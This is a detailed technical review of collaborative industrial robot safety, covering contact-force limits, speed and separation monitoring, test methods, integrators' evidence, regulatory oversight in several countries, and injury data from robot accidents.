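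Kirschner's group in Munich ran two experiments to measure how fast a robot arm can move an edged tool before it causes wounds. In the first, they dropped three metal shapes (a wedge, a pointed corner and a thin sheet) onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks lying on a firm base. They concluded that such tools could avoid causing open wounds below 0.5 m/s, or up to 1 m/s if the arm was light enough. In the second, a robot drove a screwdriver and a circuit board into pig claws at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. All 29 hits on bone left at most an imprint.

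For the second, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, hung pig feet and claws on a pendulum so they could swing away like a free hand, and struck them 720 times with the same three shapes. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the pointed corner cut the skin in 54% of blows when the pendulum had the mass of a hand and forearm, and in 63% when it was heavier. Below 0.5 m/s, the figures were 0% and 17%. The formula's 1.35 m/s for a free hand is therefore far too fast for a pointed tool. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which may make it tougher than human skin, so a safe speed for people could be lower still.

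### How heavy the arm really is

Much of the published criticism concerns the half-mass rule. How heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow. If someone pushes the tip of an outstretched arm sideways, it swings easily around a joint. Pushing it straight back towards the base is like pushing on a pole, because no joint can give way. A method that Oussama Khatib, a robotics researcher, published in 1995 calculates this effective mass:

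1/m = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the blow, M describes how the arm's mass resists joint movement, and J converts joint movement into movement of the contact point. M and J depend on the arm's posture, so the result changes as the arm moves.

The half-mass rule gives the same effective mass in every posture. For the Franka Emika arm, a light cobot, it gives 5.5 kg. In the posture that Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) tested, Khatib's method gave 2.9 kg.

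Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the half-mass rule lowers the permitted speed. They sampled positions throughout the same arm's workspace and 20 directions of impact at each. For a blow to the chest, the permitted speed was 57% of the average speed that Khatib's method allowed. For the hand it was 90%, because the reduced mass can't exceed the hand's 0.6 kg however heavy the arm is. If the hand is trapped, the arm's mass again matters a great deal.

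The rule can also permit too high a speed, because in some postures the arm's effective mass is more than half its moving mass.

Svarny and colleagues measured this effect. At the same speed, the force of a downward blow varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was highest low down and close to the base. The equation they fitted to the UR10e's results gives about 210 N for a blow at 0.3 m/s far out and high up, and more than 500 N near the base. The ISO formula predicts 320 N everywhere. An integrator relying on it would slow the arm unnecessarily in some parts of the workspace and exceed the limit in others.

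Even the simple rule requires data on the mass of the robot's joints, which integrators may not have. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms and found reliable joint-mass data from only one manufacturer, Universal Robots. For the UR10e, they arrived at an effective mass of 10.9 kg, whereas Svarny and colleagues' figures give 15 kg, partly because their arm had a protective skin. For a trapped hand, that difference changes the permitted speed by about 17%.

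### One contact, several readings

A larger disagreement is about which calculation to use. ISO/TS 15066 first separates clamping from impact only by whether the body part can recoil. Elsewhere, as Kirschner and colleagues point out, it adds duration to the definitions. A modern cobot may strike a hand against a table and spring back within a tenth of a second. The trapped hand suggests clamping, but the contact is short enough to suggest an impact. A guide from the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria described clamping as lasting longer than half a second, which could lead an integrator to treat such a blow as an impact.

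Kirschner and colleagues worked out five ways to assess this contact and compared them for a human hand. For those that relied on the formula, they calculated the permitted speed for each robot arm, then drove the arm into a measuring device at two distances from its base and checked the force against the 280 N limit.

| Reading of the contact | Permitted speed | Measured force |
|---|---|---|
| Impact, with the hand's normal mass of 0.6 kg | 1.25–1.29 m/s | Not tested, since the researchers expected more than 500 N |
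| Impact, but the hand cannot move | 0.28–0.40 m/s | 289–427 N closer to the base, 228–292 N further out |
| The same, with Khatib's effective mass (Franka Emika arm only) | 0.55 m/s | 413 N closer to the base, 347 N further out |
| Clamping, limit of 140 N | No formula, so the integrator must measure | |
| Clamping by place but short, limit of 280 N | No formula, so the integrator must measure | |

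For the same arm and hand, the first reading permits three to four and a half times the speed of the second. Those speeds would break the limit by a wide margin, so the first reading is wrong for a trapped hand. The second reading also failed, because all four arms exceeded 280 N closer to the base.

The third reading should have been the most accurate because it used the arm's true effective mass, but it exceeded the limit by more than the second did for the same arm. The half-mass rule had overstated the arm's mass, which partly made up for something missing from the model. The researchers think a realistic model would also need the arm's sensitivity to contact, its force thresholds and its braking distance, which depend on a controller whose workings manufacturers keep secret. They concluded that nobody should use the formula to estimate such blows to the hand. For the back, the formula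 mostly overestimated the force instead, by more than 100 N.

Kirschner's co-author Haddadin owned shares in Franka Emika, so he had an interest in rules that let cobots move faster. But the results don't all favour faster robots, since the Franka arm exceeded the limit under the group's own refined estimate of the mass.

The permitted speed depends heavily on how the limits are interpreted. *SafePR* argues that if its robot releases a clamped hand quickly enough, the impact limit should apply, which would allow speeds of 1.8 to 2.6 m/s. The tests used a pylon in place of a hand, and the paper acknowledges that the two differ in mass and stiffness.

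### Is the formula conservative?

The main defence of the formula is that its simplifications tend to make it cautious. The limits are based on pain rather than injury. The model also assumes that the person's tissue absorbs all the collision energy, though padding, friction and flexible joints absorb some of it. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe the half-mass rule as conservative, and the average results of Zanella and colleagues support this. The formula is also more practical than an accurate one that needs a full model of the arm, because anyone can work it out on paper.

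The defence holds for free contacts with heavy body parts, such as the chest or back, where the errors mostly make the robot slower than it needs to be. It is weak for trapped hands, where the tests in Munich and those by Svarny and colleagues in Prague both found forces above the prediction. Hands are also the part of the body that works closest to the robot. Being cautious on average doesn't protect a worker whose hand is under the arm in a posture where the formula underestimates the force.

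The formula works best as a first estimate of the speed, corrected by measuring the force at the places where the arm could trap someone.

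## Speed and separation monitoring: sensors in place of a fence

Force limiting keeps the arm slow and usually light, so it doesn't suit a robot that has to move an engine block or keep up with a fast production line. Bdiwi and colleagues consider force limiting difficult for any robot with a high payload, because so much mass is moving. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot stay strong and fast, and uses sensors to stop it before anyone can reach it.

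Price is another reason to choose this method. In *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, Slovák, Melicher and colleagues (2021) estimated that a cobot costs 50% to over 100% more than a conventional robot, and thought it better to keep the conventional robot and add sensors.

### How much distance the robot needs

The method depends on the protective separation distance, which ISO defines as the closest that any dangerous moving part of the robot system may come to a person. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it by adding six terms:

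S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The sensors and controller take 0.1 s to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 s to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.1 m |
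| S_s | The robot's stopping distance | 0.2 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.1 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.4 m |

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the separation distance. When the system doesn't measure how fast people move, the standard assumption is 1.6 m/s. Within half a metre of the robot, the assumed speed rises to 2 m/s (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small, which shortened the distance by 18 cm. Someone who lunges forward can easily exceed that speed.

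The distance grows quickly if the sensors are slower or the robot carries a heavier load and needs longer to stop. In these variations, everything else stays as in the example:

| Case | Reaction time | Stopping time and distance | S_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 s | 0.4 s, 0.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Slower sensors | 0.5 s | 0.4 s, 0.2 m | 2.4 m |
| Heavier load | 0.1 s | 1.0 s, 0.5 m | 2.7 m |
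| Both | 0.5 s | 1.0 s, 0.5 m | 3.7 m |

For a robot with a 2 m reach, a round mesh fence at the minimum gap of 12 cm would enclose about 14 m². A fixed monitored zone would cover 36 m² in the original example and about 100 m² in the last case, so a fixed zone around a heavy robot may not save any floor space. People can walk through the zone, unlike a fenced area, but the robot stops when they do.

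ISO allows the distance to vary, which recovers some of this space. The system then measures from the arm's current position, and the controller solves the formula for the highest safe speed at the present distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting speed formula. With the paper's values for a Universal Robots arm, the robot must stand still if a person is within 0.49 m. It may approach the person at up to 0.56 m/s from 1 m away and 1.4 m/s from 2 m away.

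### What the sensors detect

The standards leave the choice of sensor to the integrator, as Joe Falco of the US standards laboratory NIST told Tech Briefs. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the robot stops when somebody breaks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a flat fan of light over the floor, often at ankle height, and typically monitors two zones. The robot slows when someone enters the outer warning field and stops when they enter the inner protective field.

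A scanner detects people in only one plane, so an ankle-high scanner can miss a hand that reaches far ahead of the person's feet. To account for this, the reach allowance for a scanner is 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times its height above the floor, according to Slovák and colleagues. A scanner 200 mm above the floor needs an allowance of 1.12 m, which would raise the example's distance from 1.4 m to 2.3 m. For light-beam devices that detect small objects, the allowance is eight times the amount by which the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 mm. A light curtain that detects anything 30 mm wide needs an allowance of only 13 cm.

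Scanners and light curtains can't distinguish a person from a trolley, so the robot stops for both. Camera systems can watch a volume instead of a plane, but they may still be unable to make this distinction. Slovák and colleagues note that Pilz's SafetyEYE camera system could neither recognise people nor make exceptions for expected objects. In their own experimental cell, supply trolleys carried radio tags, and the robot kept its speed when a tagged trolley came near, an exception they did not extend to people.

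All of these sensors need a clear view and can miss a person standing behind a pillar or a stack of parts. In 2012, NIST researchers added a check for blocked views to a system that tracked people with several laser scanners (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*). The safe response to a blocked view is to assume that somebody may be there, which makes the robot stop more often.

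A sensor that replaces a fence also has to be safety-rated, meaning it detects its own faults and stops the robot when one occurs. In 2022, the International Electrotechnical Commission published a specification for camera-based protective devices, which Parma and colleagues credit with bringing certified systems for tracking people onto the market.

### FreeMove

Turning cameras into a safeguard takes a lot of work, as FreeMove, a system from the Massachusetts company Veo Robotics, shows. According to Veo Robotics, up to eight sensors around the cell measure distance by timing reflected light. Each has two imagers, so the system can check every pixel. A computer with two motherboards processes the data, and a separate safety processor compares the results. The Robot Report says the system can override the robot's program and stop the robot if there is any fault. The duplicated gate switch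 on a fence works on the same principle, but FreeMove applies it to millions of measurements instead of one contact.

Intel explains in a case study of the product's chips that the software uses the 3D data to identify the robot, workpieces, people and areas hidden from view. The software then slows or stops the robot according to the separation rule. Because it recognizes workpieces, a large part moving through the cell doesn't have to trigger a stop.

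Veo sold its first systems in 2019, but its large manufacturing customers wanted a version with a safety certificate. That took 35 engineers two more years, chief executive Patrick Sobalvarro said in an interview reported in *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023). The team couldn't reuse its research software. It wrote the safety version from scratch in a separate code base, because it had to understand every way the software could fail.

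The testing company TÜV Rheinland certified FreeMove in April 2021, according to *Veo Robotics Announces ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove, Available Now* (2021). It certified the system to performance level d, with a design that tolerates a single fault, which is what ISO 10218 generally required of safety functions in 2011. Veo described FreeMove as the only certified system on the market that monitored separation dynamically in 3D. Certification also meant that TÜV Rheinland had to review every later change to the software.

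Automation World's *Safety Certification Issued for Industrial Collaborative Robot Technology* reported that Veo worked with the robot makers ABB, Fanuc, KUKA and Yaskawa, and that companies in the aerospace, car, appliance and construction equipment industries were testing the system. In August 2024, Symbotic, which builds automated warehouses, announced that it had bought substantially all of Veo's assets and would integrate FreeMove into its own systems (Symbotic, 2024). The price was $8.7 million (Crowe, 2024, *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M*), a little over half of what Veo had raised in one earlier funding round. Neither company gave a reason for the sale. The low price suggests that sales had not covered the cost of developing and certifying the product, but it doesn't show that the technology was unsafe or didn't work.

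### Needless stops

A monitored robot stops or slows whenever a person could reach it, even if the person doesn't intend to. Parma and colleagues measured how much this can slow a robot in a 15,000-second simulation. A robot arm moved parts back and forth while the researchers replayed recorded movements of a person nearby. With standard monitoring, which assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps, or one every six minutes.

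Another controller in the comparison used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the closest approach, and could also steer slightly around the person. It completed 789 laps, one every 19 seconds, and reached 93% of the programmed points. A version that could make larger detours completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

Some of the gain came from reducing the safety margin. In tests on a real arm, the robot sometimes kept moving towards a person who was already closer than the minimum distance, because the person had moved faster than the controller predicted and the arm couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues write that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee only holds if people move as the model assumes. They suggest a larger distance allowance, which would reduce the gain in speed.

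Evidence from working factories is scarcer. For *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) installed a camera in two production cells that laser scanners already protected. Over several shifts, the camera recorded where people went and whether they were working at the cell or just passing. The researchers then replayed these paths against several possible protective fields and counted the stops each would have caused.

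A large field lets the robot run fast but detects more passers-by, while a small field requires the robot to brake harder or move more slowly. Heavy robots often can't brake harder without overloading the drives, the fixture or the workpiece, so they have to slow down. In one of the cells, the best compromise shortened the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells, though Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative because they studied only two cells. They didn't publish the number of needless stops.

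The two companies allowed the trial only because the camera had no influence on the robot, so its errors couldn't make the cell less safe. A safety engineer had to approve each proposed change. Even so, the companies were reluctant to alter a cell that had passed its acceptance test, because any change required a new risk assessment. The researchers found no further customers. They recommend choosing the best field before a cell goes into service, which would avoid a second assessment, but records of how people move around a cell exist only once it is running.

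The time lost to each stop also depends on how the robot restarts. Bdiwi and colleagues would require a worker to confirm the restart in cells that people enter only in exceptional cases. They would let a robot that shares a task with a person stay powered during the stop and resume by itself once the person has moved away.

### Missed people

Missing a person is a worse error than stopping needlessly. Bricher and Müller tested four deep-learning methods for locating people in camera images that also record depth. They measured the longest delay between capturing a person and slowing the robot, and the distance that someone walks in that time:

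| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Locating body joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m |
| Drawing a box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m |
| Outlining the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m |
| Outlining each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m |

In some poses, the box method failed to detect the person at all, and increasing the separation distance doesn't help when that happens. The joint method had trouble with arms and partly hidden body parts. More than 5 m from the camera, errors could exceed half a metre.

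The cameras still made the robot more productive. It tightened three screws on an engine block in 22.8 seconds with the best camera method, 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner and 35.1 seconds when it always moved at the slowest permitted speed. That method was the best despite having the longest delay, partly because it coped better when something hid part of the body. The trial involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller stress that theirs is not a certified safety system.

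A performance level doesn't fully address the risk of missing people, because a camera in perfect working order can still fail to detect somebody crouching behind a pallet. Approval therefore also has to cover what the sensor can detect, in which postures and lighting, and at what distance.

### Limiting a hazard or monitoring it

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that, in practice, force limiting and separation monitoring both cap the robot's speed. Force limiting sets the cap by how much energy a body part can take, while separation monitoring sets it by how far away the person is. The difference matters most when the robot fails to detect someone. A force-limited arm is already moving at a speed chosen for contact, so the blow should be tolerable. A monitored robot may hit the person at full speed, and in DLR's simulations a large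 robot struck a trapped jaw with many times the force needed to break it.

ISO 12100 prefers reducing a hazard to safeguarding against it. Force limiting partly reduces the hazard itself, while monitoring is a safeguard that leaves the hazard as large as before. A fence is also a safeguard, but it blocks people without having to detect them. A monitored cell has no barrier, so its safety depends on the sensor, the controller and the brakes all working in time.

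Most force-limited arms also rely on control functions to keep their speed down. Only an arm too weak to cause harm can do without them. Combining force limiting with separation monitoring doesn't remove this dependence either. Bricher and Müller's robot moved at up to 1.6 m/s when nobody was near and slowed to between 0.05 and 0.2 m/s for contact, depending on the body part at risk. If the camera missed someone, the arm could strike at 8 to 32 times the permitted speed.

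Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, expect that monitoring or ordinary separation will often remain the better choice for fast applications, because the contact limits are restrictive. That choice is reasonable if the integrator can show that detection and braking work in the actual cell. Both can get worse even if no component fails, for example when someone stacks boxes in front of a sensor or gives the robot a heavier part to carry.

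## What an installer must prove before the fence comes down

An integrator who relies on power and force limiting must show that any contact stays within the limits before anyone works beside the arm. Suppose a small manufacturer wants a cobot to take metal brackets from a tray and press them into plastic housings while a worker at the same bench fits the cables. The brackets come in two sizes, and the worker's hands are often a few centimetres from the gripper.

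*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), lists the evidence such a cell needs. Under EU law, the arm alone is "partly completed machinery", and its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity. The arm, gripper, brackets, tray and fixture together make up the machine, and whoever combines them must assess it and declare that it meets the law. A manufacturer that sets up the cobot itself therefore takes on the integrator's duties.

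### Listing the contacts

The integrator starts the risk assessment by working out how a person could touch the arm. DGUV's typical cases include reaching in deliberately or by reflex, leaning over to watch, dealing with a fault, catching a falling part and bumping into the arm. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a test procedure from an EU-funded project, does not normally count fainting or vandalism as foreseeable misuse.

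At this bench, the gripper could press a hand against the tray, a bracket could press one against the housing, and the arm's elbow could press a forearm against a shelf post. The integrator should remove as many of these contacts as possible before measuring any. DGUV wants the layout to rule out contact with the head, and it accepts clamping only of the hands and arms. A trapped worker must also have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. In the Michigan accident of 1984, the rescuers had to use another robot's pendant.

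ISO 12100 prescribes the steps of a risk assessment but lets the assessor choose how to find hazards. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, cite criticism that current practice relies mainly on expert knowledge, brainstorming and checklists. These methods may work poorly in shared workspaces, where human behaviour is hard to predict and practical experience is limited. In their technique, the assessor divides the job into tasks, considers how each could go wrong, scores the risks and ranks them. They demonstrated it on a simulated assembly workstation, so it is unclear whether, in a real cell, it would find hazards that a checklist misses.

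### One fault must not disable it

DGUV expects the arm to have safety functions that limit its force or torque, its speed and the space it can move in. At this bench, the space limit keeps the arm below head height. If the controller lacks one of these functions, the integrator must add it or choose another arm.

The functions must reach performance level d with a redundant structure, which ISO 13849 calls category 3. According to slides on the Japanese labour ministry's website, this means that no single fault in any part may disable the safety function. Where reasonably practicable, the controller must detect the fault by the next time the function is needed, and the robot must then stay in a safe state until someone repairs it. For example, two separate channels could each measure the speed of a joint. If one freezes, the other can still stop the arm, and the difference between their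 readings reveals the fault. Where detection isn't reasonably practicable, the first fault could go unnoticed and a second could then disable the function.

An integrator can't check any of this by looking at the arm, so this evidence has to come from the maker. It doesn't show whether the settings are right. If someone enters a speed limit of 1 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s, a level d controller will reliably enforce the wrong limit. The integrator has to find such errors by measuring.

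### A spring, a pad and a film

The measuring instrument stands in for the body part, using a spring and a pad that together imitate how it yields. The rubber or foam pad sits on a plate mounted on the spring, and a load cell records the force. For a hand, DGUV specifies a spring of 75 N/mm, which compresses by less than 2 mm at the clamping limit of 140 N. For the abdomen, it specifies a spring of 10 N/mm under a soft pad 21 mm thick, and the spring compresses by 11 mm at the limit of 110 N.

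A thin film on top of the pad records the pressure. DGUV's *Development of a force/pressure gauge* describes two kinds of film. One turns a deeper red where the pressure is higher, and the tester scans it to map the pressure. The other measures electronically, up to 700 times a second.

Under the COVR procedure, the tester fixes the instrument to a stiff frame at the place where the arm could trap the hand, at right angles to the arm's movement. The robot warms up for an hour and then runs its final program with the real gripper and bracket. The tester turns off any protective feature that is not safety-rated, so that the arm can't pass the test because of a feature that might fail in use. The arm then runs into the instrument, preferably three times.

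Each run gives a peak force and pressure for the first half second and another pair for the time after it. For the back of the hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 N and 380 N/cm² at first, then 140 N and 190 N/cm². Kirschner and colleagues note that the instruments apply these limits automatically, whether or not the body part could have moved away. DGUV also applies the higher limit to the first peak of a clamping contact. In practice, testers therefore apply the higher limits to a short blow to a trapped hand, although how to classify such a blow is disputed.

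The contact fails the test if any reading exceeds its limit. The integrator then lowers the force and speed settings and, if the pressure is still too high, adds larger surfaces, padding or a flexible gripper. According to DGUV, pressure is usually the deciding value when a hand or forearm is trapped, because tools and workpieces have edges. Pressure is likely to be the deciding value for metal brackets too.

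### How many tests

COVR calls for a test of every clamping contact in the risk assessment, with every combination of tool, workpiece and safety settings. At this bench, the contact at the tray needs one test with an empty gripper, and the contact at the housing needs one for each of the two bracket sizes. The elbow needs three more, because it could trap a forearm while the gripper is empty or holding either bracket. That makes six tests, or 18 runs at three runs each.

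DGUV is more lenient and considers a few selected contacts enough if the cell and the arm's path are well planned. If the head and neck are out of reach, the tester may also use the 75 N/mm spring for every body part, because changing springs made little difference to the force in practice. An integrator following DGUV might need only two or three tests.

With so few tests, the choice of locations matters. Svarny and colleagues found that the force of a collision depends on where in its workspace the arm strikes, so a tester who picks a convenient spot far from the base could miss the worst contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of 2,250 collisions with three robots, describes on-site measurement as indispensable because padding, stop settings, direction and speed affect one another.

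Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to test one contact point for one body part, including about six trials to find the fastest permissible speed. Testing six such combinations would take just over five hours, not counting pressure measurements. They estimate that even a minor change to a cell can take a working day, which in their view makes flexible cells uneconomical. COVR requires revalidation after any change to the program, so adding a third bracket size would mean testing again. This gives integrators a reason to test few points and users a reason to change a program without telling anyone.

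### A method that came after the limits

ISO gave no specific guidance on testing its contact limits when it published them in 2016, according to Sirris, a Belgian technology centre. DGUV's guide filled the gap in Germany the following year. In December 2018 the American trade association RIA published a voluntary technical report, RIA TR R15.806, *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications*. It covers instruments, calibration, the number of tests, and testing after repairs and modifications. RIA warns that no force-limited robot is safe "out of the box". It also states that ISO's force limits come from studies of minor injury, which supports the view that the force and pressure limits rest on different standards of harm.

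ISO did not publish its own measurement method, ISO/PAS 5672, until November 2023, more than seven years after the limits. That document, *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts*, covers crushing and impact, and includes a way to convert readings from a fixed instrument when the person could move away. It does not cover how to identify contact hazards or who is responsible for measuring. If the integrator overlooks the shelf post, the rest of the file can be correct and still omit the contact that injures someone.

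### How far to trust the reading

The instruments agree fairly well on force. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, struck three commercial instruments with a linear motor and a pendulum. The peak forces differed by about 5% on average and up to 10%. One instrument's heavier moving parts made it overshoot by 10 to 25% in fast contacts. That error leads an installer to run the arm slower than necessary, but does not make it more dangerous. The researchers work for the German insurers' institute, which also developed an instrument that a company sells under licence, according to DGUV's *Test apparatus*. They kept the three manufacturers anonymous.

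Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, reviewed 68 studies and were more pessimistic. Instruments can read too low when an impact lasts less than about a hundredth of a second. A rigid mounting makes them read too high for impacts to a body part that could move away. Flat pressure films fit badly against curved or sharp tools, which can produce false peaks, and they can reach the top of their range during hard impacts. Some of the review's wording is stronger than its evidence. For example, it cites Zimmermann and colleagues for "extreme variances" between certified instruments, although their comparison found differences of 5 to 10%.

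For the bench, the problems with the film matter more than the low readings. The force on a trapped hand peaks after about 22 milliseconds in the spring model, which is slow enough for the instrument to follow. But the pressure under the edge of a bracket probably decides whether the cell passes, and it is the value the instruments measure least reliably.

Results can also vary from one run to the next. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports clamping tests with a certified instrument that gave 98 ± 44 N, or an estimated 117 ± 53 N without the extra foam. The paper concludes that the robot is safe under the ISO standard because its calculated forces were higher than the real ones. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the readings follow a normal distribution, about a third of the contacts would exceed the limit, and three runs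 in a row would still pass about 30% of the time. Some of the spread came from the test itself, since the reading depends on whether the arm hits the middle of the instrument. Even so, an integrator would do better to judge a contact by its highest reading than by its average.

### The finished file

The table shows the evidence for the bench, mostly following DGUV's list.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who gets it |
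|---|---|---|
| Declaration of incorporation and proof of the safety functions' reliability | Maker of the arm | Integrator |
| Risk assessment and technical documentation | Integrator | May stay with the integrator |
| Force and pressure limits for each expected contact | Integrator | Buyer |
| Declaration of conformity, CE mark and type plate | Integrator | Buyer |
| Operating instructions | Integrator | Buyer |
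| Risk assessment of the workplace | Employer | Employer |
| Inspection, normally once a year | Employer | Employer |

The integrator doesn't have to give the buyer its risk assessment, even though the buyer, as the employer, must then assess the same workplace. An employer who hasn't seen the integrator's assessment may not know which contacts it considered and which it ruled out. The employer's assessment must also cover things the integrator can't know, such as whether a second person will be nearby.

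The training requirements are limited. DGUV calls for operators with sufficient qualifications and experience, and for rules of behaviour posted on the machine, but its list of minimum documents does not include a training record. DGUV tells employers to measure the contacts again after the program or parts change. After wear or a repair, a few reference measurements or the robot's internal tests can be enough.

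### Who checks

In most of Europe, nobody outside the project has to review this file before production starts, though the integrator can pay for an independent check. For example, the Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* advertises impartial measurements to strengthen a CE marking.

In Germany, insurers' inspectors also check installations. According to Universal Robots' *Safety standards*, an older overview for customers, they mainly check whether the CE marking and risk assessment exist. This could catch a company that skipped the process, but not one that overlooked a possible contact between the robot and a worker.

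South Korea's national rules, reproduced in Hyundai Robotics' *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, require a fence at least 1.8 metres high, with some exceptions. The employer may leave it out if the labour minister accepts that the robot meets Korean or internationally recognised safety standards. The exemption doesn't specify what evidence the minister needs, and it doesn't mention contact measurements at a particular bench.

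In Taiwan, the employer must prepare a safety assessment report. According to Taiwan OSHA, the island's workplace safety agency, the robot must also conform to ISO 10218, its national equivalent or a similar standard. Under Japan's 2013 notice, either an assessment or conformity is enough.

| Place | What allows work without a fence | Outside check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe | The integrator's own declaration | Normally none |
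| Germany | The same | Normally none, but insurers advise, test and inspect |
| South Korea | Conformity with a recognised standard | The minister must accept the conformity |
| Taiwan | Conformity with a standard and a safety assessment report | None mentioned in the agency's announcement |
| United States | No specific permission needed | None |

In the United States, employers are mostly held accountable after an accident, since OSHA rarely issues citations over robot standards and usually does so after a death. RIA, which publishes the test methods, states that it doesn't determine whether any robot or cell complies with them. American employers have the most freedom to decide what to put in the file, but a file with little evidence will be hard to defend after an accident.

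### How well firms comply

The evidence on compliance is weak and mostly indirect. Scibilia and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests* that the exact measuring procedure was still unclear to users and integrators who wanted to assess their own cells. IDEC's *Specialist staff supports collision force measurement tests* describes a Japanese manufacturer that bought a cobot without knowing whether it could run without a fence, and only later learned that it needed a force test. That is one customer's experience, and IDEC has a reason to publicise it because it sells help with these tests. Neither source gives the share of fenceless cells that have a complete file, and inspectors who check mainly that documents exist would not discover how good the measurements are.

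### What nobody had to report

None of these regimes made permission depend on injury data from fenceless robots already in use, and none requires firms to report contacts routinely afterwards, though there are a few partial exceptions. Before ISO published its limits, Britain's safety regulator examined the evidence for them and for the test methods in HSE's *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, but this was a review of a draft, not a factory trial. DGUV's guide draws partly on accidents known to its expert committee, and DGUV lists accidents and crashes among the events that can change a cell's contact forces. In the United States, OSHA collects reports of severe injuries from employers, and Hamrikova and colleagues cite a study that found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. These reports cover all severe injuries, including those from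 both fenced and fenceless robots.

These records leave out light squeezes below the limit, though including them would help show whether the risk assessment was right about where and how often people touch the arm. The data should be easy to collect, because a force-limited arm has to detect a contact to stop. The employer could count those stops, as long as someone sorted out the false alarms.

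## What injury records show about robots with and without fences

Employers don't have to report a light bump from a robot, but serious injuries appear in death registers, reports to regulators and insurance claims. Comparing fenced and fenceless robots requires knowing which injuries involved a robot, whether that robot had a fence, and how many people worked near each kind. American researchers have become fairly good at identifying robot injuries, but they know much less about whether those robots had fences, and their studies don't include the number of people exposed.

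### Forty-one deaths

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, looked for robot-related deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles this census with the states and usually confirms each case from at least two documents, such as a death certificate and an investigator's report. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He read the matches and confirmed that a robot had played a part in 41 deaths.

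| Feature of the accident | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary | 34 | 83% |
| The robot hit or trapped the victim while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Somebody was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 | 59% |
| The description mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

The figures for maintenance and cages are minimums, since Layne could count only what the descriptions mentioned. A mention of a cage doesn't necessarily mean the victim was inside it, and some robots in the 31 descriptions that don't mention a cage may still have had one.

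Seventeen descriptions specified the maintenance work, and in 12 of them the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, jobs that take people behind the fence. Maintenance was recorded in 42% of deaths before 2005 and 73% from 2005 onwards. Better records may explain part of the rise, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

The number of deaths stayed steady, with seven in the first six years and then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. Over roughly the same time, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot may have fallen. But worldwide installations are a poor substitute for a count of robots in American factories, and totals this small could hide a considerable change in either direction.

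Seven of the deaths involved mobile robots, which often travel among people without a fence. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, describe one at a water bottling company in Washington State in 2015. A driverless forklift sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an object in its path. Investigators believe that a dock coordinator went to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without using the emergency stop. He was probably under the raised forks, where the sensors couldn't detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted by itself and the forks came down on him. As in the Japanese researchers' account of Urada's accident, a worker dealt with a fault and the machine then resumed its cycle.

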